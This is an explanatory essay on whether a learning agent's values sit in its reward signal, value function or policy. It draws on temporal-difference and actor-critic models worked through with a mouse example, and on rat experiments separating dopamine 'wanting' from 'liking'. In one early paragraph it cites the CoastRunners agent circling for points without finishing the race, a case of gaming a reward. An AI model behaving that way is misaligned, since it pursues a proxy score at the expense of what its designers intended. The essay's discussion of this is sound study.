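# Are an agent's values in its reward signal or in its learned policy?

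## The parts of a learning agent, and what it would mean for one of them to hold its values

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns, by trial and error, to act in ways that get it more of a numerical reward. The agent can be a robot, a language model or a game-playing program, and psychologists and neuroscientists use much of the same mathematics to describe how animals learn. Several things about such an agent could be called its values. A reward scores what the agent does while it learns. Many agents also store estimates of how much reward each situation leads to. Every agent also ends up with a tendency to do some things rather than others.

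The question of which part holds the agent's values matters mainly when the parts disagree. For example, people with an addiction can crave a drug they no longer enjoy, and an AI system can keep up a behaviour in circumstances where nothing rewards it. Anyone who wants to know what such a system values then has to decide whether to look at the signal that trained it or at what it learned.

### Reward, policy, value and model

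At each moment the agent has some information about its situation, called its state, and takes an action. It then receives a single number, the reward signal, and enters a new state. While the agent is learning, the reward signal determines how it changes. The reward function is the rule that assigns a number to each situation or action, and the agent receives only the numbers. For a robot that collects empty cans, an engineer might write a reward function that gives +1 for every can and −3 every time somebody has to rescue the robot because its battery is flat.

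A reward function can also differ from what the engineer hoped for. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives the example of an agent that learned to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by circling to collect points, without ever finishing the race. The learning had worked, but the score was a poor stand-in for racing. This mismatch is between the designer's intentions and the reward function. The question of where an agent's values are concerns another possible mismatch, between the reward function and the agent.

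The policy is the agent's learned mapping from situations to actions, or to probabilities of actions. It is usually written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. The policy is enough by itself to determine how the agent behaves, and it can be as simple as a lookup table or as complicated as a large neural network.

The value function is the agent's learned estimate of the total future reward that follows from a situation or action. "Value" here means a forecast, which is not its everyday meaning. Sitting down at a restaurant table brings no food, but it has a high value because food usually follows. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, makes the same distinction between reward, which measures immediate performance, and value, which measures long-run performance. Researchers usually discount future rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay.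 With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 39% of the same reward on the next step.

Some agents also have a model of the world, which predicts the state and the reward that would follow an action. With a model, an agent can compare plans before it acts on any of them.

### How reward changes the other parts

Agents commonly learn their value functions by temporal-difference learning, which corrects each estimate in the light of the next one. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a short overview by one of the field's pioneers, sets out the simplest version. The agent leaves state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then computes a prediction error:

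δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is what the agent had expected from s. The sum r + γV(s′) is what it has found, namely the reward it got plus the discounted value of the place where it has ended up. The error, which many neuroscientists believe dopamine neurons broadcast in the brain, is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse. The estimate then moves part of the way towards what the agent found:

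V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The step size α sets how far the value estimate moves. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) explains the rule with a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese. In this version, the cheese is in a dish across the cage, and the mouse gets it only by walking there when the sound plays. The cheese gives a reward of r = 1 and ends the trial (so V(s′) is 0), and α is 0.5. The sound starts with a value of 0, and the mouse happens to walk to the dish on each of the first three trials.

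| Trial | Value of the sound before | Prediction error | Value of the sound after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

The reward is 1 every time, but the error shrinks because the mouse expects more of that reward on each trial. By the tenth trial, the cheese hardly changes the mouse's expectation.

Value can spread to events that reward never follows directly. Suppose that a light now comes on before the sound, and that γ is 0.9. When the sound begins, the mouse has received no reward, but it is in a state it values at 0.875. This stored estimate now raises the light's value, as the cheese earlier raised the sound's. The error for the light is 0 + 0.9 × 0.875 − 0, or about 0.79, so the light's value rises to about 0.39.

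None of this yet makes the mouse walk anywhere. For that it needs a way of choosing, and policy-gradient methods train one directly. If θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, such as the weights of a neural network, the basic rule is:

θ ← θ + βG ∇ ln π(a|s)

G is the total reward that followed action a, β is another step size, and ∇ ln π(a|s) is the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely in that state. The agent becomes more likely to repeat what it did, in proportion to the reward that came after. It can act this way without storing any estimate of value, so some researchers who doubt that brains represent values explicitly have preferred such models. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, argue that this preference is misplaced because policy-gradient methods are not value-free, even though they need no explicit value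 for acting. The rule above supports their argument at least in that G multiplies every change to the policy.

An actor-critic agent has a value function, the critic, and a separate policy, the actor. The critic's prediction error δ replaces G in the actor's rule, so the actor learns to repeat actions that turn out better than the critic predicted. Barto recalls that in 1983 he, Sutton and Anderson used an early agent of this kind to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart. The actor in this design receives reward only after the critic's expectations have been subtracted from it.

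The mouse's actor can be a single number θ, with the mouse walking to the dish with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0, the mouse walks half the time. With β = 4, the three trials in the table raise that probability to 88%, then 90%, then 91%.

### When the reward stops

If we switch learning off by setting both step sizes to zero, and also take the cheese away, the actor's number stays where training left it. The mouse still walks to the dish 91% of the time when the sound plays, and it is just as likely to do so on the thousandth trial without cheese. Reward explains how the mouse came to have this tendency, but the mouse needs no reward signal to act on it.

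With learning left on, the missing cheese lowers the value of the sound much more than it lowers the mouse's tendency to walk. The error on the first empty trial is 0 − 0.875, and over three empty trials the value falls to 0.44, 0.22 and 0.11. If the mouse walks over each time, its probability of walking falls only to 88%, 86% and 85%. As the value approaches zero, so do the errors, and the actor's probability of walking settles at about 83%. The mouse then expects almost nothing from the sound but usually walks over anyway. This happens because walking has no penalty in the example; a small penalty for each trip would eventually train the behavior away. Real mice are more complicated than this model, but the arithmetic shows that an agent's estimates and its tendencies can diverge even though a single error signal trained both.

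Language models fit the same description, with the language model as the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains how developers start with a model that can already follow instructions, have people compare its answers, and train a reward model (a neural network that scores outputs) on those comparisons. They then use the scores as the reward for further training. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, an automatic grader can supply the reward instead. A formula connects a reward model to the policy that ideal training would produce from it, but the two are separate things, and the finished language model ordinarily answers the public with no reward model attached.

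### Three things "the agent's values" can mean

Textbooks tend to settle the question by definition. "A reward signal defines the goal of the agent," according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. This definition rests on the reward hypothesis, the claim that every goal or purpose can be thought of as the maximisation of a reward signal. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list the hypothesis among three dogmas of reinforcement learning and ask whether it should be a basic assumption of the field. Even if it is true, it implies only that some reward function expresses any given goal, not that a particular agent's goal is the reward function that trained it. A teacher who gives out sweets for correct sums has set the pupil a task, but the pupil may come to care about sweets, sums, praise or none of them.

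It helps to distinguish three meanings of "the agent's values". The phrase may mean the standard used to train the agent, which for the mouse is the rule that cheese counts for 1. It may mean the stored estimates that steer the agent's choices, such as the 0.875 that the mouse attaches to the sound, though whether that number steers anything depends on the kind of agent. Or it may mean the agent's dispositions to choose, such as the mouse's 91% chance of walking to the dish. Gabriel found a similar ambiguity when people say that AI should follow human "values", by which they may mean instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences or interests. Revealed preferences, which an observer infers from a person's choices, are the closest human counterpart to an artificial agent's dispositions.

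The training standard is also ambiguous. De Font-Reaulx points out that theorists use reward both as the signal that updates an agent's estimates and as the thing the agent is trying to get. Standard theory stipulates that one number fills both roles, but de Font-Reaulx argues that nothing in people seems fit for both. If reward is an innate signal set off by food, sex and bodily harm, then science and love are only means of setting off the signal, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that did so. If reward is the achievement of goals that people acquire, such as proving a famous conjecture, then something other than those goals must have guided people in learning them.

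De Font-Reaulx proposes treating reward signals as evidence. In this account, the mind tries to estimate a hidden quantity, "basic value", and a burst of reward is evidence about that quantity, much as a signal from the retina is evidence about how far away an object is. A person who knows that a reward is artificial can discount it, as they would an optical illusion, and someone who reads that a doughnut has 600 calories can want it less without tasting anything new. But the proposal depends on a quantity that nobody has measured, and the case for it rests on argument more than experiment. The estimates can also go wrong. If the hidden target is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar, they never settle on the right values. Still, one can reject basic value and accept the more modest claim that a signal can train an agent without being what the agent pursues.

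### Changing one part at a time

To find out which part an agent's choices depend on, we can change one part, hold the others fixed, and see whether the choices change. Suppose we do this to the trained mouse with its actor and critic, keeping learning off. Raising the reward for cheese from 1 to 100 doesn't change the mouse's choices, because rewards no longer reach the policy. Erasing the critic's 0.875 doesn't change them either, because the critic affected the policy only during training. But if we reset the actor's number to zero, the mouse goes back to walking half the time.

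The answer would be different for another kind of mouse. Barto describes agents that keep no separate policy and, apart from occasional exploration, take the action with the highest estimated value. Such a mouse stores one number for walking to the dish and one for staying put, and lowering the first below the second is enough to keep it at home. A mouse that plans with a model of the world changes its choice as soon as the model predicts bad cheese.

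| Change to a trained agent, with learning off | Acts from stored action values | Simple actor-critic | Plans with a world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward function | No effect | No effect | No effect unless the agent finds out |
| The stored values | Choice changes | No effect | Choice changes if planning uses them |
| The separate policy | Has none | Choice changes | Has none in the simplest case |
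| The reward that the model predicts | Has no model | Has no model | Choice changes |

Many agents combine these designs. The essay *Reward Function Design* notes that actor-critic agents that can also plan ahead generally judge a plan by the learned value function, not the true reward function. It adds that training tends to make the value function approximate the reward, but that the two will differ in situations unlike those in training. Erasing the critic of such an agent would change its choices a good deal, whereas erasing the simple mouse's critic changed nothing.

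In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a version of the test on rats. They trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then removed the lever and let the rats eat pellets freely. They injected some of the rats with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until those rats would no longer touch the pellets. A day later they returned the lever, but pressing it delivered nothing. The injected rats pressed it less than the others from the start, although they had never pressed the lever and then felt sick. The experimenters had changed the pellets' value to the rats without changing the rats' past experience with the lever. The usual explanation is that these rats were consulting a model of what the lever led to, though not every psychologist accepts it.

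Adams then varied the amount of practice. Spoiling the pellets sharply reduced pressing in rats that had made 100 rewarded presses, but had little effect in rats that had made 500. The rats with more practice behaved like the mouse at the empty dish, pressing for pellets they would have refused to eat. Repetition alone can therefore change whether choice depends on the worth of the outcome or on a stored tendency, even within one species and one task.

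The test has two weaknesses. First, changing the reward while an agent is still learning eventually changes everything else as well, so a different choice after retraining does not show that the agent was consulting the reward when it chose. Second, some changes alter choice without altering anything we would call a value. A deafened mouse stops coming to the sound because it can no longer hear it. The rats are better evidence because the injections left them able to press the lever, yet those with less practice mostly did not press it.

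## The evidence that wanting and liking are separate in the brain

The rats in Adams and Dickinson's experiment showed how much they valued the pellets by pressing a lever or leaving it alone. Most measures of reward work this way. Researchers record how much an animal eats, which food it chooses or how hard it works, and infer that it enjoys what it pursues. But if one brain system drives pursuit and another produces pleasure, lever presses measure only the pursuit.

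Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, propose that dopamine, a chemical messenger between neurons, produces "wanting", while other systems produce "liking". "Wanting", or incentive salience, is the pull that a reward or its cue has on attention and action. "Liking" is the immediate pleasure reaction to receiving a reward. In the 1980s, the leading theory was that dopamine produced pleasure, and that animals on dopamine-blocking drugs worked less for food because they no longer enjoyed it. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recall that they believed this too and expected the drugs to spoil a rat's enjoyment of sugar, but the drugs did not.

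"Wanting" and "liking" are in quotation marks because neither process has to be conscious. For example, Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which participants were shown happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. The faces changed how much the participants wanted a drink afterwards, although the participants detected no change in their feelings.

### Reading "liking" from a rat's face

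To measure enjoyment apart from pursuit, Berridge and Robinson used the taste reactivity test, which Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren had introduced for rats in 1978. A researcher implants a thin tube leading into the rat's mouth, puts the rat in a box with a transparent floor, and pumps in 1 ml of a solution over one minute. A mirror under the floor reflects the rat's mouth into a video camera. Someone then watches the recording in slow motion, sometimes frame by frame, and counts the reactions.

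Tongue protrusions and paw licks count as "liking", while gapes, chin rubs, forelimb flails and a few other movements count as disgust. Rhythmic mouth movements are a poor guide to either, so they count as neutral. Sugar produces mostly "liking" reactions, and bitter quinine produces mostly disgust reactions. Apes and monkeys make comparable faces at sweet and bitter tastes, and so do human babies on their first day of life.

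Because the test doesn't require the rat to seek, choose or pick up the solution, researchers can use it on an animal that no longer does any of these things.

### Rats without dopamine

Berridge and Robinson produced such animals with 6-hydroxydopamine, a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons. They injected it into 28 rats where the fibres that supply the striatum run close together, and gave ten other rats the same injection without the toxin. The striatum is a large structure deep in the forebrain. Researchers have long studied its lower part, the nucleus accumbens, in work on reward.

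Rats with this damage can still walk, chew and swallow, but they ignore food under their noses and would starve without tube feeding. Twelve of the rats ate nothing on their own from the week after surgery until the taste tests ended on day 17. When given sugar water directly into the mouth, these twelve made about as many "liking" reactions as the control rats did. They made more of these reactions to a strong solution than to a weak one, and they reacted to quinine with normal disgust.

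The result depends on how much dopamine the rats had left, since a small remainder might be enough for pleasure. On average, the twelve rats had lost 90% of the dopamine in the upper striatum and 74% in the nucleus accumbens. Eight had lost about 99% in the upper striatum but only 85% in the accumbens, and just three had lost 99% in both. The eight made more "liking" reactions than the controls (an average of 5.9 against 3.3), but the three with the greatest loss did not. Those three also showed slightly more disgust at weak sugar (3.0 reactions against 1.4), but none at strong sugar. Three rats are too few to rule out a modest loss of pleasure, but their reactions make it hard to believe that lost pleasure explains why the animals stopped eating altogether.

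The researchers then tested whether rats in this condition could learn a new dislike. They gave eight of them an unfamiliar sweet mixture, followed by an injection of lithium chloride, the nausea-inducing drug that Adams and Dickinson had used. After three pairings, the rats reacted to the mixture with as much disgust as control rats did. The three most depleted rats all learned the dislike, though one of them still made as many "liking" reactions as before. The experiment didn't test whether these rats could learn a new like, but it does count against the idea that all learning about rewards needs dopamine as a teaching signal.

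"Liking" could also rise without dopamine. Diazepam, a sedative, increases normal rats' "liking" reactions to food, and it did the same in the depleted rats. In the three with the greatest loss, reactions to sugar rose from 4.7 to 14.3, although the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

### Whether the reactions measure pleasure

Rats whose forebrain is disconnected from their brainstem still lick at sugar and gape at quinine, and so do babies born without most of their forebrain. This is one reason to doubt that the reactions measure liking. Berridge and Robinson accept that some of these reactions almost certainly occur without conscious pleasure, but they claim that in an intact animal the reactions express the forebrain's evaluation of a taste. The lithium experiment supports this. Rats without a working forebrain never learn to gape at a taste that made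 them ill, but the dopamine-depleted rats did learn to, so their forebrains must still have been controlling their facial reactions.

Nader and colleagues suggested instead that the reactions track the sensory qualities of a taste, such as sweetness or bitterness. On this view, rats gape at sugar that once preceded illness because it now tastes bitter to them. Berridge and Robinson answer that people who go off a sweet food after being ill say it tastes as sweet as ever but is now unpleasant. Hunger likewise makes people enjoy sugar more without making it seem any sweeter. Their answer assumes that rats resemble people in this respect, which is plausible, but rats can't report how things taste to them.

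Wise, who had proposed the pleasure theory of dopamine and later withdrew it, objected that the test measures only whether an animal is ready to swallow. But readiness to swallow and "liking" don't always change together. When rats with damage to the central amygdala lack sodium, they don't drink more salt water or swallow more of it when it flows into their mouths, yet their "liking" reactions to it increase as much as those of normal rats. A full rat refuses food but doesn't gape at it.

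I̶t̶ remains true that the test works only for tastes, and that it can't show what an animal feels.

People can rate their own feelings. In several studies that Robinson and Berridge review, lowering people's dopamine reduced how much they wanted rewards, including drugs, without reducing how much they liked them. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons, gave normal ratings to sugar and to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes, even when they were apathetic about rewards in general.

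Robinson and Berridge are summarising the evidence for their own theory here. But Dayan, who offers a different theory of what "liking" is for in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (2022), also describes as excellent the evidence that dopamine plays no part in the main facial reactions. Amphetamine and cocaine are harder for the theory to explain, because they raise dopamine and make people euphoric. Berridge and Robinson discussed such drugs as a possible problem in 1998. Amphetamine and cocaine also affect other chemical messengers, so the euphoria need not come from dopamine.

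### More pursuit without more pleasure

If dopamine produces "wanting" alone, raising it should make animals pursue rewards harder without enjoying them more. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a 2015 review, reports that rats with raised dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet food, eat more and work harder for it, while their "liking" reactions stay the same.

Berridge and Elliot Valenstein passed a current through an electrode in the lateral hypothalamus, a region where stimulation makes rats eat avidly. The current didn't increase the rats' "liking" reactions, and if anything it increased their disgust reactions. This is evidence against the obvious explanation for the eating, which is that the current makes food taste better. The current affects many kinds of neuron, so this experiment can't show by itself that dopamine was responsible.

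Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, used a more selective method and a target that no rat would normally seek. They made certain neurons in rats' central amygdala sensitive to light, so that a laser could activate them. In one group, these neurons had D1 receptors, one of the main types of dopamine receptor. Each rat then spent time in a chamber with a metal rod that shocked the rat on contact. The laser came on whenever the rat was within 2 cm of the rod.

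Control rats, whose neurons did not respond to the laser, touched the rod a few times and then kept to the other end of the chamber. They averaged 1.75 shocks a day over three days, while the rats with light-sensitive D1 neurons averaged 14.5. The D1 rats sniffed, touched and chewed the rod, and stayed close to it between shocks. When a barrier the size of a shoebox blocked the way, they climbed over it about 13 times in 20 minutes, and about ten of those crossings ended in a shock. Stimulating neurons with D2 receptors, another main type, produced no attraction, but that group had only four rats.

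Nguyen and Berridge tested whether the rats put up with shocks simply because the laser was pleasant. They let the rats turn on the laser themselves, with no rod present. About 60% of the D1 rats did so, some of them hundreds of times, and the rest never did. The rats that never turned it on still took 13.8 shocks a day from the rod, compared with 17.1 for the others. But there were only four such rats, so the laser may well have added some attraction of its own.

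A loss of fear alone would not give the D1 rats a reason to climb a barrier, though they may have been less afraid of the rod. On the first day, they spent only 13 seconds kicking bedding at it, which is how rats defend themselves against a threat, while control rats spent about two minutes.

On the fourth day, with the laser off, the D1 rats took about two shocks each, no more than the controls. When the laser returned on the fifth day, they went back to taking 11.5. This suggests that the attraction depended on brain activity at the time, and that the rats had not come to value the rod in any lasting way. The evidence isn't conclusive, since two painful contacts might be enough for the rats to unlearn a stored attraction.

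### The salt experiment

A salt experiment gives stronger evidence that "wanting" can depart from what an animal has learned. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with three metal levers. (This is Mike Robinson, not Terry Robinson, who co-authored the 1998 and 2024 papers.) When one lever slid out of the wall with a sound, a tube squirted salt solution into the rat's mouth. The solution was about three times as salty as seawater, and the rats gaped in disgust. A second lever was followed by sugar solution, and a third by nothing. The solutions came whether or not the rats pressed anything. The rats soon learned to nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

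After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats overnight with a diuretic and a hormone that together produce a state of sodium deficiency. The rats had never been in that state before, because laboratory food contains plenty of salt. The next day the salt lever appeared again, without the salt solution. The rats went straight to it, sniffed and gnawed it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, even though the solution had tasted disgusting every time they had tried it. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the lever that was followed by nothing, so the injections hadn't just made them more excitable.

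This result separates "wanting" from stored value. An agent that learns by temporal differences would have stored a negative value for the salt lever, and only new experience of salt could have raised it, but the rats changed their behaviour without any new experience of salt. The result does not show "wanting" without "liking", because more than 80% of the rats also made "liking" reactions towards the end of the lever's appearances, and they liked the salt when it finally came.

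Other experiments seem to contradict this one, as the 2024 forum post *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* points out. When rats have learned to perform an action for salt, making them short of sodium does not always make them perform it more. They may first have to taste salt while short of sodium and find that it is good. Robinson and Berridge suggest that the results differ because a rat deciding whether to act relies on its memory of how good salt was, whereas a distinctive cue for salt can become attractive directly. This explanation is reasonable, but they reached it by comparing separate experiments and did not test both kinds of behaviour in the same animals.

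Salt may also be a special case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that the taste of salt normally lowered the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below its usual level. After the rats were depleted of sodium, salt produced larger bursts of activity than sugar did. The researchers knew of no other food that can switch between punishment and reward depending on the body's state. Evolution may have given rats a mechanism for salt that they lack for most other things.

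### "Wanting" as learned value adjusted for the body's state

Hunger makes food more attractive to an animal, and cold makes warmth more pleasant. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), the psychologist Frederick Toates proposed in the 1980s that the body's state affects learned cues in the same way. How strongly a cue attracts an animal would then depend on the body's current state as well as on what the animal has learned.

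Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, turned this into a formula. In the standard theory, the learned value of a cue is r + γV(s′). Zhang and colleagues add a factor κ (kappa) for the body's current state. In most cases κ multiplies the reward:

"wanting" = κr + γV(s′)

When κ is 1, the body is in the same state as during learning, and "wanting" equals learned value. Hunger raises κ for food above 1, and a full stomach lowers it towards 0. Suppose the mouse from the previous section has learned to value its sound at 0.875, and a large meal then lowers κ to 0.2. The "wanting" triggered by the sound drops at once to 0.175. The learned value stays at 0.875, so the "wanting" returns when the mouse is hungry again.

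Multiplication can't account for the salt lever. If its learned value is −1.3 and κ is 5, the product is −6.5, and the rat ought to run from the lever faster than ever. For cases where bad turns to good, Zhang and colleagues add the logarithm of κ instead:

"wanting" = r + ln κ + γV(s′)

With the same numbers and no later reward expected, this gives −1.3 + 1.61, or about 0.3, so the lever becomes mildly attractive. Making κ negative in the multiplying version would also turn −1.3 into a positive number, but it would reverse the order of preference among several salt solutions, making the nastiest the best. Adding a constant raises all their values equally, which keeps their order.

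The group tested the multiplying version with two cues in a row, followed by sugar. Since κ applies only to the reward that comes next, raising it should strengthen the cue just before the sugar and leave the earlier cue unchanged. With a reward of 1, γ at 0.9 and κ at 2, the pull of the later cue doubles from 1 to 2, while that of the earlier cue stays at 0.9. The group recorded from the ventral pallidum, a region that receives signals from the nucleus accumbens. Amphetamine mainly increased firing to the later cue, as did repeated doses given earlier. It did not do the same for the earlier cue, which best predicted the sugar, or for the sugar itself.

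The model is loosely constrained, because nobody has measured κ independently and the modeller chooses between multiplying and adding after seeing whether the value changed sign. It also requires the rat to store more information than the formula suggests. A shortage of sodium must raise κ for the salt lever but not for the sugar lever, so the rat has to remember which lever means salt as well as a number for how bad each lever is.

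### "Liking" as a first estimate

Zhang and colleagues' formula describes "wanting" but doesn't explain why animals should also have "liking". Dayan's answer is that liking, such as the pleasure of a sweet taste, gives an animal an immediate guess at a food's value. The actual value depends mainly on the food's nutrients, which the gut takes a long time to detect. By then the animal has done many other things, and it is hard to learn which of them led to the food.

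Dayan borrows a technique called potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999 to make artificial agents learn faster. It adds a guess φ (phi) about how good each state is to the prediction error:

δ = r + [φ(s′) − φ(s)] + V(s′) − V(s)

(Dayan leaves out discounting here.) "Liking" corresponds to the term in square brackets. When a sweet taste arrives, φ goes up and the animal gets an immediate positive signal. When digestion is over, φ comes back down and the animal gets a negative signal of exactly the same size. The guess can therefore speed up learning without changing what the animal finally learns.

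Dayan simulated three foods that differ in sweetness and nutrition. The table shows the learned value of a cue that comes before each food, in a version of the simulation shortened to one step between taste and digestion. The step size is 0.4, as in the original.

| Food | Guess from taste | Reward from nutrients | After 1 trial | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very sweet, no nutrients | 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
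| Not sweet, very nutritious | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.32 | 1.33 | 1.91 |
| Moderately sweet and nutritious | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The sweet but useless food is attractive at first and then loses its appeal, while the nutritious one slowly catches up. These curves are predictions, since Dayan knew of no experiment that had compared three such foods. Related evidence comes from rats that lick one liquid while a pump puts another into their stomachs. In the long run, how much they consume depends more on what reaches the stomach than on what they taste.

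The proposal explains why "liking" and "wanting" usually agree, and why they can disagree for a while. It explains lasting disagreement less well, because it implies that "wanting" eventually follows a food's real worth. Dayan acknowledges that some procedures make animals strongly "want" things they continue to dislike. Timing is also a problem, because for the scheme to work perfectly, the guess would have to stay high until the signal from the gut arrives, and the animal would have to keep track of which food caused that signal. Rats that eat two kinds of pellet less than two minutes apart can confuse which pellet had which effect.

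### Matching "wanting" and "liking" to the parts of an agent

"Liking" could be the brain's reward signal and "wanting" its value function. In 2003 Samuel McClure, Nathaniel Daw and Read Montague identified "wanting" with the learned value of a cue. The main evidence against their view is the salt lever, whose learned value was negative when the rats began to gnaw it.

"Liking" is also a poor match for the reward signal. In the simplest agents a fixed rule scores each outcome, but a rat's reaction to the same solution changes with its need for sodium. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) instead describes an agent whose reward depends on how far its body is from balance. This can explain why salt tastes good to a rat that needs it, but it can explain the lever result only if the agent also applies the rule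 to a remembered taste. The rats that learned to gape at a sweet mixture are a further problem, because their reaction to the taste had come to include a prediction of illness. "Liking" therefore seems to be partly a value estimate, which fits Dayan's account better.

*Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning* (2026) compared three theories of what makes people consciously feel good or bad about an outcome during a learning task. The size of the reward, the prediction error and the comparison with what might have happened all contributed to the feeling, and no single quantity in the learning equations matched it.

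"Wanting" and a policy both concern what an animal does, but the rats' behaviour looks more like attraction to an object than like a practised response. The salt rats approached a lever that training had taught them to turn away from, and the rats at the shock rod climbed a barrier they had never met before. A policy could still produce the salt rats' behaviour if it took the body's sodium level as an input and evolution had built in the right reaction. But then what the rat inherited would explain the behaviour much more than its training would.

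A planner with a model of the world has one advantage, which is that it can remember that the lever means salt. But if it judges salt by past experience, it will avoid the lever, much as rats sometimes fail to work for salt until they have tasted it again. Planning is even less help in explaining the rats' behavior toward the shock rod, because by the third day they had touched it dozens of times and had good reason to expect pain.

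Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, rejects the need for two separate systems. He argues that motivation is the state of working for an expected reward, emotion is the state that follows when the reward arrives or fails to arrive, and the same brain systems define the reward in both. On this view, the dopamine-depleted rats could have still valued sugar normally and lost only the link from value to action. The depletion experiments alone can't rule this out. The stimulation experiments are harder to explain with a single value, because the animals pursued food without showing any sign of liking it more, and also pursued a rod that hurt them.

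Of these proposals, Zhang and colleagues' formula fits the salt and amphetamine results best. Its "wanting" combines a memory of what the cue predicts with a reading of the body's present state, so it does not match any single part of a standard agent. This "wanting" can push the animal towards something that has a negative stored value.

Standard artificial agents have no separate part for "liking" either. Reward only drives their learning. An engineer could add Dayan's φ, but it would only aid learning. The depleted rats did nothing to get sugar but still reacted to it when they received it. An actor-critic agent with its policy removed and its learning switched off would have no measurable reaction to reward.

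## Whether dopamine teaches the brain values or actions

Dopamine affects learning as well as motivation. Animals tend to repeat whatever they did just before a burst of it, and many neuroscientists regard the burst as a teaching signal. They disagree about whether it corrects stored estimates of how good things are, which the animal consults when it chooses, or changes the animal's tendencies to act without any such estimates. If it changes only the tendencies, an animal could become very good at getting rewards without storing what any of them is worth.

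### Dopamine as a prediction error

In experiments from the 1980s and 1990s, Wolfram Schultz recorded the firing of single dopamine neurons in monkeys that were learning to expect drops of juice. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) pointed out that the firing behaved like the prediction error δ in temporal-difference learning. When juice came without warning, the neurons fired a burst. Once a monkey had learned that a cue came before the juice, the neurons fired the burst after the cue, and the juice no longer changed their firing. If the juice then failed to come, the neurons fired less than usual at about the time it was due.

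A prediction error is different from a reward. As the mouse learned about the cheese, the error shrank while the reward stayed the same. A prediction error is also different from a value. If the mouse fully expected one piece of cheese and found two, the error would be 1, the same as for its first piece. The error would be 0 whether the mouse got a feast it fully expected or expected nothing and got nothing.

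Dopamine prediction errors contain enough information to teach an agent values that match monkeys' preferences. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* (2014) describes a test with two gambles that both paid 0.65 ml of juice on average. One paid either 0.5 or 0.8 ml, and the other either 0.1 or 1.2 ml. The researchers fed monkeys' recorded dopamine responses into a temporal-difference model for 1,000 simulated trials per gamble. The model learned a higher value for the riskier gamble, which the monkeys also preferred.

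But the same signal could have taught an agent to pick the riskier gamble without storing a value for it. One error can train both a critic and an actor, so researchers cannot tell which of them the brain has by recording the error.

### The case against stored values

*Value-free reinforcement learning* (Bennett, Niv and Langdon, 2021) proposes that policy-gradient learning, which directly adjusts tendencies to act, is often the simpler explanation of how animals learn from reward.

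Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that brains do not ordinarily use values to make choices. They use "value" to mean the worth of a single item on a scale that covers everything, so that a brain could compare an apple with an hour's rest by comparing two numbers. This is narrower than a value function, which estimates total future reward.

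They give the example of an actor-critic agent with four possible actions, which yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After training, the actor's weights for these actions may be 0, 0, 1 and 0. The agent now chooses perfectly, but its weights don't show how much juice each action yields. The third and fourth actions yield the same amount but have different weights, and the fourth has the same weight as the first despite yielding three times as much. The critic stores a value only for the situation as a whole.

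Sripada (2026) opposes this view in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* but illustrates it with rock-paper-scissors. The best policy against a skilled opponent is to play each move a third of the time. These thirds are instructions about how often to play each move, not estimates of what it is worth. If both players received £10 just for turning up, every move would be worth £10 more, but the best policy would stay the same.

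Hayden and Niv's behavioural evidence includes an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues. People learned to choose between two options that sometimes brought a reward, and between another two that sometimes brought a punishment. The experimenters then offered them the worse of the rewarding options alongside the better of the punishing ones. People tended to choose the punishing option. This would be strange if they were comparing values stored on a single, absolute scale, but it makes sense if they had learned a tendency to pick one option in each pair and avoid the other. It would also make sense if they had stored values relative to the average of each pair, so the experiment is mainly evidence against absolute values.

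The evidence from neurons is similarly mixed. Some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, fire more when a monkey sees a better option. But in the original experiment, their response to the same option was low when a better one accompanied it and high when a worse one did. Hayden and Niv think this looks more like the result of a comparison than a value used to make one. They suggest testing whether the neurons respond the same way to two offers of 0.05 ml of juice as to one offer of 0.10 ml, which should happen if the neurons represent amounts on a common scale. They knew of nobody who had tried this.

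Sripada cites brain-imaging studies in which activity in the ventral striatum and part of the prefrontal cortex increases with the expected value of food, money, attractive faces and many other things. Activity there also predicts how people trade these goods against each other. These findings make a common scale of value more plausible, although attention and readiness to act also increase when people see something they prefer.

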